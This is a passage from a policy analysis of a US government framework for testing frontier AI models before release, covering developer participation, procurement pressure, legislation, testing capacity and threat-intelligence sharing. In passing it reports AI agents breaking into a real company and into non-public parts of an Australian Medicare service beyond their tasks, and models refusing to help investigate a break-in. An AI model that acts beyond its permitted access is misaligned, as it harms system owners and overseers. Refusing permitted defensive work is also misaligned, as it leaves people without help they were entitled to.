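These are the clearest known cases of the US government changing the release of an AI model. Neither happened under the framework, which the agencies didn't finish until August, although the GPT-5.6 preview looked much like the early access for trusted partners that the order describes. We know much more about the delays than about their benefits. Anthropic made changes to address the government's objections, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google to join White House AI safety meeting*, but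 outsiders can't tell how much harder the models are to misuse as a result.

The Fable 5 case also makes the incentive to volunteer less clear. HSF Kramer reports that Anthropic had given the government a preview of the model before release and worked with officials to reduce the risks, yet it still received the directive. Suppose that a shutdown costs a developer $5m a day for 18 days, or $90m. Cooperating is worth $9m to the developer if it lowers the chance of a shutdown from 20% to 10%, but nothing if it makes no difference. It could even hurt the developer, because testers might find a flaw that alarms officials.

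HSF Kramer takes a more favourable view of cooperation. Anthropic negotiated instead of suing and had its models back in under three weeks, much less time than most lawsuits take. That is good evidence about how to respond to a directive, but it is weaker on whether to hand over a model in the first place.

### The August briefing and Astra

On August 4 officials briefed companies on the finished framework. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta attended, according to The Standard's *Trump admin to review 'closed' AI models before release*. *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026), published by the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reported that more than ten companies were there in all. It also cast some doubt on whether the framework was finished, because people at the meeting were still discussing whether they needed another meeting to settle details.

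Attending a briefing doesn't commit a company to anything, and the companies may not have known much beforehand. Earlier that day, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not yet seen the details, according to Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*. This is hard to reconcile with Axios' report that three of them had commented on a draft, unless the draft was vague or the agencies changed it later. Some people in the industry worried that companies that weren't invited wouldn't opt in because they didn't know enough about the framework, according to Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns*.

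The best-known submission is OpenAI's Astra model. In early September, Altman described the review as productive and said that close engagement with "the safety institutes in the U.S., the U.K. and elsewhere" would become more important, CBS News reported. CAISSI is the American safety institute, so some or all of the testing may have been done under OpenAI's older agreement with it. Altman's remarks don't establish whether the NSA designated Astra as a covered model, how long the testers had it or whether OpenAI changed anything because of what they found.

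The position of each developer in early September was roughly this:

| Developer | Confirmed | Reported | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI** | Testing agreement since 2024; limited launch of GPT-5.6; says it submitted Astra | At the August briefing | What testers found in Astra, and what OpenAI did about it |
| **Anthropic** | Testing agreement since 2024; switched off two models in June | At the August briefing; had shown the government Fable 5 before release | Whether it had submitted a model under the finished framework |
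| **Google DeepMind** | Testing agreement since May 2026 | Google at the August briefing | Whether it had submitted a model |
| **Microsoft** | Testing agreement since May 2026 | At the August briefing | Whether it had submitted a model |
| **xAI** | Testing agreement since May 2026 | | Whether it attended the briefing or had submitted a model |
| **Meta, Nvidia** | | At the August briefing | Whether they had any closed model that officials wanted to review |
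| **DeepSeek, Moonshot, Mistral** | Publish open-weight models | Exempt | Whether officials would want a closed model from them |

The public statements show that the leading closed-model developers in the United States will let the government test unreleased models, since most of them had agreed to it before the order, and that at least one of them kept doing so after August. They can't show how good the framework's coverage is, because they could be the same whether every developer had privately submitted every model or all except OpenAI had privately refused.

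The record provides even less evidence that the framework changed what companies do, since OpenAI had already been giving the government access to its models for two years. Stronger evidence would be a company without a testing agreement, such as Meta, handing over a model for the first time, or a developer delaying a release because testers had found a specific flaw.

### Developers outside the framework

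The exemption for open-weight models also covers models from Chinese developers, according to NDTV Profit's *China's Open-Weight Models Will Be Spared US Safety Tests*. The framework loses little by exempting them, because a voluntary American scheme had few ways to attract a developer such as Moonshot. The exemption matters more for American companies that publish open-weight models, including Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI, though OpenAI's main products are closed.

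The exempt models include Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July, which comes close to the best American models in some areas at a fraction of the price, according to The Straits Times. The exemption was a setback for Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who had asked for mandatory government reviews of both open and closed models.

The government can still test an open-weight model without its developer's help, because anyone can download it. CAISI evaluated DeepSeek's V4 Pro this way, and nothing in the order stops the NSA from doing the same. But attackers can download the model as soon as the testers can, so hospitals and banks lose the head start that the framework is supposed to give them.

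Exempting open-weight models may also change how closed developers behave. Martijn Rasser of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, wrote that a voluntary framework that covers only closed models "concentrates the uncertainty" on a handful of companies, The Standard reported. If a review could delay a closed release by a month but not an open one, a developer undecided between the two would have another reason to publish the weights.

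The senators who wrote to the administration in August also argued that businesses would switch to Chinese models if they thought Washington could cut off American ones without notice. They noted that one Chinese developer's shares roughly doubled after the action against Anthropic, and that Hugging Face had to use a Chinese model to investigate its July break-in because American models refused to help. The share price is weak evidence, since new Chinese models were also impressing investors that summer. The refusals came from safeguards that developers chose for themselves, although the senators suspect that American companies are overcorrecting in response to an opaque government process.

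Some models are outside the framework because nobody has scheduled their release. The order sets no date by which anyone other than the developer would examine such a model, unless the developer asks for an early decision. After the break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, Republican Senator Jim Banks asked the Treasury secretary about oversight of unreleased models (Office of Senator Jim Banks, *Sen. Banks Recommends Oversight of Unreleased AI Models*, 2026).

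### The government as a customer

Every leading developer wants to sell to the federal government, and Anthropic's experience shows how badly that relationship can break down. In March 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to lower its guardrails on autonomous weapons. Trump and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, also set out a six-month phase-out of Anthropic's tools across the government. Tom's Hardware reported that a federal judge called the designation "Orwellian".

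By late June a court had temporarily blocked both the designation and the ban, according to Tillipman. The litigation was continuing, and HSF Kramer expected decisions in late summer or autumn.

This dispute was about how the government could use Anthropic's models, not about testing them before release. But Tillipman, who writes about government contracts, thinks it helps explain why developers welcomed the order, since they had all just seen what happened to a supplier that refused. She argues that federal purchasing could make the framework compulsory in practice, and describes three ways this could happen.

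Congress could do it openly, as it did when it required agencies to buy technology that people with disabilities can use. Suppliers found it cheaper to make all their products accessible than to keep a separate line for the government, so the rule changed the whole market.

The president could also do it through the executive branch. Trump's 2025 order against "woke AI" led to guidance from the White House budget office, which agencies then wrote into their contracts. The Energy Department now treats compliance as material to winning a contract and getting paid, and warns that it may terminate suppliers' contracts if they don't comply. In a memorandum signed three days after the order, the president also told defence and intelligence agencies to end contracts, where the law allows, with companies whose conduct repeatedly conflicts with the memorandum's AI policies.

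Finally, an individual agency could favour companies that take part. Suppose an agency scores bids out of 100 and gives five of those points for having gone through the review. One company hasn't taken part and earns 82 points for everything else. Its rival earns 80 but gets the extra five for taking part, so it wins by 85 to 82. The first company is likely to take part next time, even though no rule requires it. Tillipman expects this sort of preference to come first and to become a minimum requirement later, as happened with the federal cloud programme, FedRAMP.

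The pressure can also reach developers with no federal contracts. A contractor that builds an AI model into its product is responsible for what it certifies to the government, and may demand the same assurances from the model's developer.

The agencies' lack of expertise makes this more likely. Few procurement offices can judge a frontier model's hacking ability, and none wants to be blamed for choosing one that causes a disaster, so they are likely to rely on somebody else's test. In March CAISSI signed an agreement to support the evaluations on a central platform where agencies try out and adopt AI tools.

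Tillipman's article is a forecast from June, before the framework existed, and she doesn't cite any contract that already required a review. Her argument is also weaker for developers that earn most of their money from consumers or abroad, or that give their models away.

### Is it a licence in all but name?

The Center for American Progress argues that the framework is voluntary in name only. It cites the action against Anthropic, the request to OpenAI and the unpublished rules, which it says together create a licensing system, though none does so alone. It says the June directive starkly contradicts the order's disclaimer about mandatory licensing.

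Critics elsewhere on the political spectrum also see the framework as compulsory in practice. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called it a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime", according to Semafor. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, calls it a system of soft compliance. She told 高 that a company cannot realistically refuse once the White House decides that its model is a security risk.

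The legal contradiction is smaller than the center suggests. The disclaimer begins with the words "Nothing in this section", so it only rules out using section 3 to create a licence. Section 5(a) of the White House text preserves any authority the law already gives a department, and the Commerce Department relied on its existing export powers. The White House could therefore have made the order's promise sincerely, even though it gives developers very little protection.

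Whether the department used those powers lawfully is a separate question. The senators asked what authority the department would rely on to restrict foreign nationals inside the country, and how a company could appeal. According to HSF Kramer, export controls had never before restricted access to a frontier AI model. Anthropic didn't challenge the directive in court, but Legion, a legal technology company whose Canadian staff lost access, sued the government.

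In practice, the center seems right about June. OpenAI wanted to launch GPT-5.6 openly, the government asked it not to, and OpenAI launched it broadly only after the administration agreed. OpenAI could have refused, but it had just seen a competitor lose two products with 90 minutes' notice. That is close to a licence for that one model. It is much less clear that every developer now needs permission for every release. A normal licensing system has published criteria and applies to everybody, while these were two improvised interventions over a few weeks. OpenAI and Anthropic both complained that the approach was inconsistent and hoped the framework would make it more consistent.

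The center accepts that the government may sometimes need to restrict a model, and that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate, but it objects to a president doing this in secret and without limits. Such unchecked power would let officials, for example, accept the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner before an election and reject the Democratic National Committee. The center wants Congress to grant a temporary power to restrict models, with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a right for Congress to overrule the president.

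This kind of pressure could lead more developers to take part but disclose less. A company that joins because it fears a ban will hand over a model, but it has a reason to keep quiet about the model's faults. Anthropic lost 18 days of business over a reported jailbreak, so the next developer to discover one may hesitate to tell the government. Aviation regulators solved a similar problem by promising not to punish pilots who report their own mistakes. The published order contains no such promise to developers.

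### How likely is a binding law?

A binding law has become more likely since the midterm elections in November 2026. Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House of Representatives and 56 in the Senate, and more than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said that AI and data centres strongly influenced their choice, according to Lau and colleagues.

The majorities are still too small for Democrats to enact a law on their own. Most bills need 60 votes to pass the Senate, so Democrats would need four Republicans. Overriding a Trump veto takes two-thirds of both houses, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes, so Democrats would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. The administration has given little sign that it would accept a testing law. Sean Cairncross, then the national cyber director, said in August that a regulatory regime would "strangle" innovation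 and be obsolete within 48 hours, according to NDTV Profit.

The bill with the most momentum, the FRONTIER Act, may not make testing compulsory for developers either. It began as a joint proposal by Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, but Trahan is reworking it and may proceed without him. The reported changes would expand safety incident reporting and require disclosure and audits when companies use AI to build new AI with little human involvement. They would override state laws only where those laws are weaker.

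Other proposals do deal with testing. The Congressional Research Service mentions the Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act, which would require evaluation of certain models before deployment, and the draft Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which covers security testing of frontier models. If the eventual law is mostly about reporting incidents, joining the framework won't do much to prevent it, so the threat of legislation gives developers little reason to join.

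Investigations could come sooner than laws, because a majority in one house is enough to hold hearings and demand documents. Committees could ask for the text of the framework, the list of companies that have joined and the reasons for the June directive. That would improve the public record a great deal even if Congress passed nothing. Some House Republicans and Democrats are already working together through the AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which has more than two dozen members and was formed to write bills and respond quickly when AI systems malfunction.

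In the economic models, companies volunteer because they dislike the threatened law and want to prevent it. Anthropic, however, has asked for mandatory testing and for a government power to block dangerous models. OpenAI also wants a federal law, mainly to replace a patchwork of state ones. Chris Lehane, its head of global affairs, would like California, New York and Illinois to pass similar AI safety laws and Congress then to adopt the common version nationwide, according to 高. Anthropic opposes overriding state laws unless the federal one is at least as strong. For both companies, the framework may instead be a way to influence a future law.

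Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has proposed something between a voluntary scheme and a normal regulator. He would copy the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, the industry-run body that oversees American stockbrokers, and give AI companies a large say in safety reviews. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has made a similar proposal.

States may act sooner than Congress. New York and California have passed frontier AI laws, which could make voluntary promises harder to abandon, though they don't give the NSA access to models. If a developer promised in its published safety framework to submit every covered model for federal review, skipping a review might expose it to a fine under California's SB 53. That risk also gives developers a reason to leave the promise out.

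Democrats gained six governorships in November and now hold 30, along with full control of six more state governments. Many of the winners campaigned on data centres and digital surveillance, so AI testing may not be their priority. The Trump administration has also tried to discourage state AI laws. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Commerce Department to list the ones it found too burdensome, and he considered withholding federal funds from states that kept them.

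### Can the government do the testing?

A developer gains little from a review if the testers are too few or too inexperienced to find anything. CAISSI has more experience testing frontier models than any other known participant, but it has lost two directors in 2026. In April its new director, Collin Burns, lost the job after four days. Burns had worked at Anthropic and OpenAI and had given up his Anthropic shares to take the post, but White House officials were reportedly worried about his ties to Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months. The head of NIST has been acting director since then, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026).

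The centre's budget of $10m a year is small for the work. At the cost Liu estimated for outside testers, it would pay for between three and 14 evaluations a year. Yet the centre completed more than 40 in the 21 months after its first agreements, or about 23 a year. Other agencies may have paid for some of the work, many of the tests may have been much smaller than the ones Liu has in mind, or her estimates may be too high. In any case, the number of evaluations is a poor measure of how thorough they were.

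More money wouldn't solve the lack of a standard process for testing how safely AI agents behave in the real world. Developers increasingly sell these agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies agent testing, gives the example of an agent that books a flight. If testers only check whether it made the booking, they can miss a serious mistake along the way. Similarly, in a hacking test, an agent might break into the practice network it was given and also attack a real company, as OpenAI's models did in July.

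The centre's independence is also in doubt. According to the Associated Press, it reports informally to a White House office, and critics of this arrangement fear the administration could alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. Others think being closer to Trump could bring the centre more attention and perhaps more money. Both could happen, but more money would do little for public trust while the centre can't publish what it finds.

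Burns's dismissal suggests the concern about politics is reasonable. It is hard to find people who can test frontier models and have never worked for a company that builds them. If ties to an unpopular developer are enough to disqualify someone, the centre will struggle to hire the experts it needs, and that developer may wonder how fairly officials will treat its next model.

It has also been unclear who is in charge. In August, 高 reported that nobody had overall responsibility for AI oversight and that Cairncross, Bessent and the Commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, were leading the work together. Since then Trump has replaced Cairncross and put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force. A developer that wants to discuss a release date could reasonably approach any of several offices and get different answers.

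The NSA may do the most important testing, and presumably has far more hacking expertise than CAISI. But the order provides no new money, so agencies have to pay for the work from their existing budgets. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Treasury didn't specifically request funds for the clearinghouse for 2027, and warns that collecting sensitive details about models in federal systems could make those systems a target. A developer has to trust the agencies to test its unreleased model properly and protect it from theft, without a public record of how well they do either.

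## How well threat intelligence reaches those who need it

A thorough review of a model protects nobody until someone fixes the weaknesses the model can exploit. The order leaves this to the trusted partners, who get a model early, and to the clearinghouse, which coordinates finding and patching software flaws. Both depend on many other organisations, most of which will never use a frontier model before its release.

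### From a model to a small hospital

Imagine a flaw in a small open-source program that unpacks compressed files. Anyone can read and reuse open-source code, and volunteers often maintain it. Dozens of companies have built this program into their own products, including a patient-record system at a 40-bed hospital. For the hospital to benefit from an AI model's discovery of the flaw, six things have to happen:

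1. A bank with early access to the model uses it to scan the bank's own software, and the model finds a way to break in through the file program.
2. An engineer confirms that the flaw is real and that nobody has reported it already.
3. The bank tells the volunteers privately, so that they can fix the flaw before attackers hear of it.
4. The volunteers write a patch. Each company that built the program into a product then has to notice and issue its own update.
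5. Somebody announces the flaw, usually with an entry in CVE, a public catalogue of software vulnerabilities.
6. The hospital realises that its record system is affected and installs the update.

The second step has become easier. Dan Lorenc, who runs the security firm Chainguard, told Cybersecurity Dive that organisations using Mythos and similar models are now much better at telling real flaws from false alarms (*AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges*, 2026). The later steps are harder. Volunteers struggle to keep up with fixes, and companies often don't know which outside code their products contain. CVE is under strain from AI-driven threats, old infrastructure and fights over its funding, according to American Banker's *A cyberdefense 'pillar' for banks faces 'existential crisis'* (2026).

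The hospital's only technician may not know that the record system contains the file program, and can't switch the system off on a busy day. After this autumn's outages from faulty patches, a careful technician would also test the update before installing it.

Meanwhile the announcement helps attackers, who can compare the old and new versions of a program to find the flaw. They can now use AI to turn a new flaw into a working attack within minutes. The security company Mandiant said in March that patches lagged behind attacks by seven days on average, Cybersecurity Dive reported. If the volunteers publish their patch on day 10 and the hospital installs it on day 40, the hospital is exposed for 30 days to anyone who has read the announcement. Keeping the flaw secret wouldn't solve this, because another model will probably find it. Speeding up the first five steps does little for this hospital,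 and may even hurt it, if the sixth stays slow.

### How much protection arrives

Suppose that companies share 60% of what they find, 40% of operators receive any given warning, and 50% of those act on it. Then 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 12% of the possible protection arrives. These rates are invented, but they show how three mediocre results combine into a poor one. They also show where an improvement would help most:

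| Change | Protection that arrives |
|---|---|
| None | 12% |
| Companies share everything | 20% |
| Everyone who receives a warning acts on it | 24% |
| Every operator receives every warning | 30% |

In this example, the weakest step is getting threat intelligence to those who need it. Making companies share everything would therefore help least, though that is the aim of most debate about information sharing.

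An average can also hide who gets the protection. Suppose the operators are 20 large banks and 80 small hospitals. All the banks receive the warnings, but only a quarter of the hospitals do, and banks are far more likely to act:

| | Number | Receive a warning | Act on it | Protection that arrives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Large banks** | 20 | 20 | 16 | 48% |
| **Small hospitals** | 80 | 20 | 4 | 3% |
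| **All operators** | 100 | 40 | 20 | 12% |

The overall figure is still 12%, but the hospitals get almost nothing. If a clearinghouse measured its success by asking its most active members, it would hear mainly from the banks.

The calculation overstates the losses for software that updates itself. When the maker of a web browser or a cloud service fixes a flaw, most customers are protected without receiving a warning or doing anything. The losses are greatest for equipment that someone has to update by hand, such as hospital scanners and the control systems of water plants.

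### Why companies keep warnings to themselves

A company that shares a warning bears the cost, while most of the benefit goes to others. Suppose a medical supplier discovers how intruders got into its network. Preparing a report for other companies would take $20,000 of staff and lawyers' time. The supplier also estimates a 1% chance that sharing leads to a lawsuit or bad publicity costing $5m, which adds $50,000 on average and brings the expected cost to $70,000. The warning would save 200 other companies $2,000 each, or $400,000 in total, but the supplier would receive none of that.

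The supplier might still share if it got something in return. If other members' warnings were worth $50,000 a year to it and only contributors received them, it would still stay silent, because sharing costs it $70,000. If a law also cut the chance of the lawsuit or bad publicity from 1% to 0.3%, the cost of sharing would fall to $35,000 and the supplier would share. But if it received everyone else's warnings whether or not it contributed, they would give it no reason to contribute, and it would stay silent even with the law's protection.

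Competition can further discourage companies from sharing threat intelligence. A company that patches a flaw quietly may gain customers when a rival with the same flaw gets hacked. AI developers are similarly tempted to keep quiet when they find a trick that defeats their own model's safeguards and might also work on a competitor's.

But competition can't be the whole explanation, because federal agencies under-share too. Some told CISA that they didn't want to spend staff time preparing information for outsiders, and others thought they had nothing unique to offer, according to *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025), an audit by the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) Office of Inspector General. A liability law would not address either of these reasons.

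### The liability shield

The United States has had such a law for most of the past decade. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 has the same initials as the agency CISA, so "the 2015 Act" is a clearer name. Its protections include the following, according to Perkins Coie's *President Trump Approves Short-Term Renewal Of CISA 2015* (2025):

- companies don't break antitrust law by exchanging cybersecurity information with each other;
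- nobody can use freedom of information laws to obtain what they share;
- they keep their trade secrets and legal privilege in the shared material;
- federal agencies can use the material only for cybersecurity purposes.

The first point addresses AI developers' legal worry about talking directly to each other, at least for information about cyber threats. But the Act covers "cyber threat indicators" and "defensive measures", so it may not cover a report that a company's own AI agent misbehaved in a test.

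Congress has let the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 lapse twice and has extended it only for short periods since its original ten-year term ended on September 30, 2025. It restored the Act that November and in early February 2026 extended it until September 30, according to Hunton's *Congress Extends Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 through September 2026* (2026). Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026) reported that the latest extension came in a stopgap funding bill. That extension expires on December 11, 2026.

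The House version of the annual defence bill would extend the Act through 2035 (MeriTalk, *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*, 2026), but the Senate version would not (Starks, *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*, 2026). Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, wants any long renewal to include limits on the agency CISA, which he accuses of having threatened free speech. The Trump administration wants a simple extension, and 35 business groups asked for ten years in a letter on November 1. Paul will lose the chair when Democrats take control of the Senate in January, which might make a long renewal easier, but only after the December deadline.

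Industry associations wrote in July that a lapse would put the clearinghouse "fundamentally at risk", and that the administration had made clear the clearinghouse depends on the Act's protections. They may be right, but they were lobbying for renewal. When the Act lapsed for about six weeks in autumn 2025, it seems to have had a limited effect on sharing, according to Computer Weekly's *US punts renewal of threat data sharing law to September* (2026). Companies might have behaved differently if they had thought the lapse was permanent. Still, lawyers at a company considering joining a new scheme will notice that its legal protection has had four expiry dates in 15 months.

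### The record of Automated Indicator Sharing

Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS), which CISA created in 2016 under the Act, is the best test of whether a liability shield is enough. This free service sends warnings between computers in a standard format. A typical warning might give the address of a server that attackers use, which a member's firewall can then block. Members can receive warnings without contributing any, like the supplier that had no reason to share.

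The inspector general has published the numbers:

| Year | Members | Warnings shared |
|---|---|---|
| **2020** | 304 | 12.0 million |
| **2021** | 150 | 9.9 million |
| **2022** | 135 | 0.8 million |
| **2023** | 88 | 1.1 million |
| **2024** | 105 | 10.3 million |

From 2020 to 2022 AIS lost 56% of its members and 93% of its warnings, but the two losses were largely separate. Half the members left in 2021, when the number of warnings fell by only 18%. Membership hardly changed the following year, but one federal agency that had shared about 9 million warnings stopped sharing them, which accounts for nearly all of the fall in warnings. The agency had security concerns, according to FedScoop's *CISA’s outreach issues hinder threat-sharing service, watchdog says*.

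The departure of the other members is harder to explain. The inspector general blames CISA for having no strategy to recruit and keep members. CISA began writing one in September 2024 and hadn't finished carrying it out a year later. The 2024 audit also criticised the agency for missing information about the programme's funding, according to The Record.

Poor quality was probably part of the problem. An earlier audit by the DHS Office of Inspector General (2022) found that CISA had made limited progress in improving the quality of its threat information in 2019 and 2020, even as membership grew. Members later told CISA that they could cope with the number of warnings but couldn't easily pick out those relevant to their own industry. Some have security devices with little storage, so they can't load everything. Many commercial security products also don't fully support the format that AIS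 uses. Our small hospital would need someone to sort through millions of warnings and enter the useful ones into its firewall by hand.

The 2024 recovery came mostly from one cybersecurity company, which joined that March and supplied 89% of the warnings in the public collection and 83% of those in the federal one. The 2024 total also adds the two collections together, so it apparently counts many warnings twice. Without that company, the total would have been about 1.5 million. If the company leaves, AIS could collapse again as it did in 2022.

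The audits measure how many warnings AIS carried, which is a poor guide to how many attacks it prevented. A million out-of-date server addresses may be less useful than one timely message about the hospital's record system. Only ten of the 135 members the inspector general surveyed replied, and all ten were private organisations. The non-federal members the auditors interviewed found AIS useful, but members who find a service useful are more likely to answer questions about it.

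Even so, AIS lost 65% of its members between 2020 and 2024, although the Act's protections were in force throughout. A liability shield clearly isn't enough to ensure sharing, though it may be necessary.

The framework's benchmark is classified, so CISA's experience with classified warnings is also relevant. In 2023 the agency sent 2,315 of them to a small number of infrastructure companies. In 2024 it sent none, because it had decided that the cost in technology and staff outweighed the likely benefit. Fewer than 2,000 people in the private sector held an active security clearance from the department that year, and probably few of them worked at small hospitals. If NSA testers learn something that defenders need, officials will have to declassify it before sharing it. The GAO has described long-standing barriers to sharing threat information, and reported in 2023 that CISA and other agencies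 planned to make it easier to declassify the harmless parts of such warnings.

### Gold Eagle

The White House unveiled the order's clearinghouse, called Gold Eagle, on July 14, 2026. That was 12 days after the order's deadline, although the clearinghouse was already operating by then, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*.

Who runs Gold Eagle has been unclear. The Record places it in the Treasury, with support from the Pentagon, DHS and CISA. According to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026), the administration hadn't specified at the launch which agency would run it day to day or how it would protect sensitive data. A law firm's client note, *AI Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), lists the Treasury, CISA and the Pentagon as joint managers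 in September.

Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute does much of Gold Eagle's daily work and operates VINCE, an existing platform for vulnerability reports. According to ExecutiveGov's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting* (2026), Gold Eagle's software takes in reports, checks them and removes duplicates. Qualifying reports become cases in VINCE, and the institute's analysts then contact the software's maker. Gold Eagle can't order anyone to fix a flaw, but *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse* (Gold, 2026) cites a White House official as saying that a team of government and industry engineers is supposed to decide which flaws to fix first and help fix them.

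The institute may not have enough analysts. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and has long worked on vulnerability disclosure, told Cybersecurity Dive that the institute lacked the funding for a programme of this size. Suppose 200 reports arrive every week and the analysts can handle 50. After eight weeks, 1,200 reports are waiting, and a new one at the back of the queue will wait 24 weeks. But if three-quarters of the reports are duplicates and the software removes them correctly, the analysts can keep up, so removing duplicates could be the most useful part of Gold Eagle.

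Most people who find a flaw will keep reporting it directly to the software's maker. Moussouris said that coordinating scans "only works on the people inside the tent", and that the more realistic gain would be stopping federal agencies from duplicating each other's work. She also warned that a central store of unpatched flaws is an attractive target for hackers.

Several experts thought Gold Eagle could do more good at the last stage, when flaws are fixed or worked around. Government agencies know which industries foreign hackers and criminals are currently attacking, so they can advise software makers which flaws to fix first. They can also suggest other ways for a hospital to protect a scanner it can't update, such as disconnecting it from the internet.

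Alex Stamos, a security executive at the firm Corridor, would leave coordination to the private sector and a rebuilt CISA. Companies have started at least three similar projects: Lightwell (IBM and Red Hat), Akrites (the Linux Foundation, with Anthropic and Microsoft) and Athena (Chainguard, with partners such as Cisco and JPMorgan Chase). Cybersecurity Dive reported that Akrites and Athena involve members of Project Glasswing and Daybreak, the early-access groups run by Anthropic and OpenAI, so these two projects overlap with the trusted partners. The three projects suggest that companies want coordination but don't need the government to provide all of it.

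In its launch statement for Gold Eagle, the White House (2026) announced that the clearinghouse had begun to take in and rank vulnerabilities, but gave no figures. A month later, Cybersecurity Dive still found the clearinghouse's value unclear. Moussouris urged the Treasury to record a baseline straight away, "or nobody will ever know if this helped". A useful baseline would include how long software makers currently take to fix a reported flaw, and how many small operators install the patch within a month. The number of reports received would be much easier to collect but, like the number of warnings in AIS, would be a poor measure of whether the clearinghouse helped.

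### Choosing the trusted partners

Trusted partners can skip most of the chain, because a company that uses a new model on its own systems finds the flaws itself and doesn't need to wait for a warning. This makes the choice of partners one of the most important decisions under the framework, but officials have published no criteria for it.

De Mooy published her figure of about 100 organisations with early access only a day after the August briefing. So it more likely counts organisations that already had access through earlier arrangements, such as those allowed to use Mythos 5 from late June, than partners chosen under the finished framework.

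Large companies have an advantage in any informal selection for early access. Big banks were among the first to use Mythos, according to Cybersecurity Dive. This is defensible, because a bank has the staff to use such a model and protect it from theft, while a small hospital probably does not. But if early access goes to organisations that are already well defended, the framework adds protection where it is least needed.

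A better criterion would be how many other people each partner can protect. Suppose a company makes record systems for 500 hospitals. If it gets the model for two weeks and fixes ten flaws, all 500 hospitals can benefit, including those that could never have used the model themselves. If one of those hospitals gets the model instead, it can find the same ten flaws but has to ask the company to fix them. Officials could favour software makers, maintainers of popular open-source programs and organisations that provide security for many small operators. They would also need to check that each partner can guard the model, and to require partners to report flaws they find in other people's software, so that a bank, for example, could not use the model to protect only itself.

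CISA has worked with a selected group through its Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC), which it set up in 2021 to plan defences with private companies. According to the inspector general, it also sends the JCDC's authorised partners bulletins about current threats, with the source's name removed. Such bulletins would be a sensible way to pass on what trusted partners learn. But JCDC partners receive information, whereas the framework's partners get to use a model that could break into their competitors' systems, so the choice of the framework's partners needs more public justification.

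Published criteria would also help organisations that officials turn down. A hospital software company that knew why it was rejected could improve its security and apply again. At present it can't know whether officials thought it was too small or too careless, or hadn't heard of it.

### When an AI agent causes the breach

Sometimes a defender needs to know that a developer's AI agent has been inside its systems. According to the AI Incident Database, on June 18, 2026, an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicines got into non-public parts of a statistics service run by Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Officials knew of no personal Medicare information that the agent had accessed. OpenAI notified the Australian government, but the database's summary doesn't give the date of the notification, so it's unclear from the summary how long the government went without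 knowing.

That interval affects how well a system's owner can respond. An owner who hears the next day can examine the system's activity records, close the security gap and check whether anyone else used it. After two months, some of those records may be gone. A public account of such an incident should therefore give the dates when it happened, when the developer discovered it and when the developer told the owner. Outsiders can then tell whether the developer failed to notice its agent's behaviour or noticed it and kept quiet.

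Slow notification also happens outside AI companies. Services Australia, the agency that administers Medicare, reported 165 data breaches to the country's privacy regulator between 2018–19 and 2024–25. It took 50 days or more to report 117 of them (71%), according to iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure*. These reports were compulsory, so a legal duty doesn't guarantee speed either, although telling a regulator is different from telling the owner of a system.

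Section 3 of the US order does not require anyone to tell a system's owner that a model has entered it. An industry proposal to address this was published on August 4 by members of Nvidia's Open Secure AI Alliance, a group of more than 120 technology organisations, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*. Under the proposed Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), companies would report AI security incidents and near misses in confidence, promptly notify any affected organisation, and analyse together what went wrong. SAFE could then publish reusable tests and guidance. An independent board would prevent any one company from controlling the findings.

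SAFE would cover incidents that Gold Eagle isn't designed for. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs, a security firm, pointed out that if an agent uses access it should never have had, there may be no faulty code to patch. He expects reports of near misses to be the most valuable, because an agent's failed attempt to cross a boundary never makes the news.

SAFE resembles NASA's confidential reporting system for pilots, but no regulator has promised to go easier on developers that report incidents. That kind of protection makes pilots willing to report. SAFE's promises of confidentiality and prompt notification may also conflict, because an organisation that learns of a break-in can tell the press. A developer might therefore interpret "affected" narrowly to notify fewer organisations. In August, SAFE was still only a proposal, and its backers were inviting others to help write the rules.

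### Does weak distribution keep companies away?

Poor distribution should in theory reduce participation, because it makes membership worth less. Suppose each member of a sharing scheme contributes ten useful warnings a year, each worth $500 to every other member, and membership costs $100,000 in staff time. With 30 members, each receives warnings worth $145,000 and stays. If half the warnings arrive too late to use, their value falls to $72,500 and members start to leave. Each departure reduces the warnings the others receive, so more members leave.

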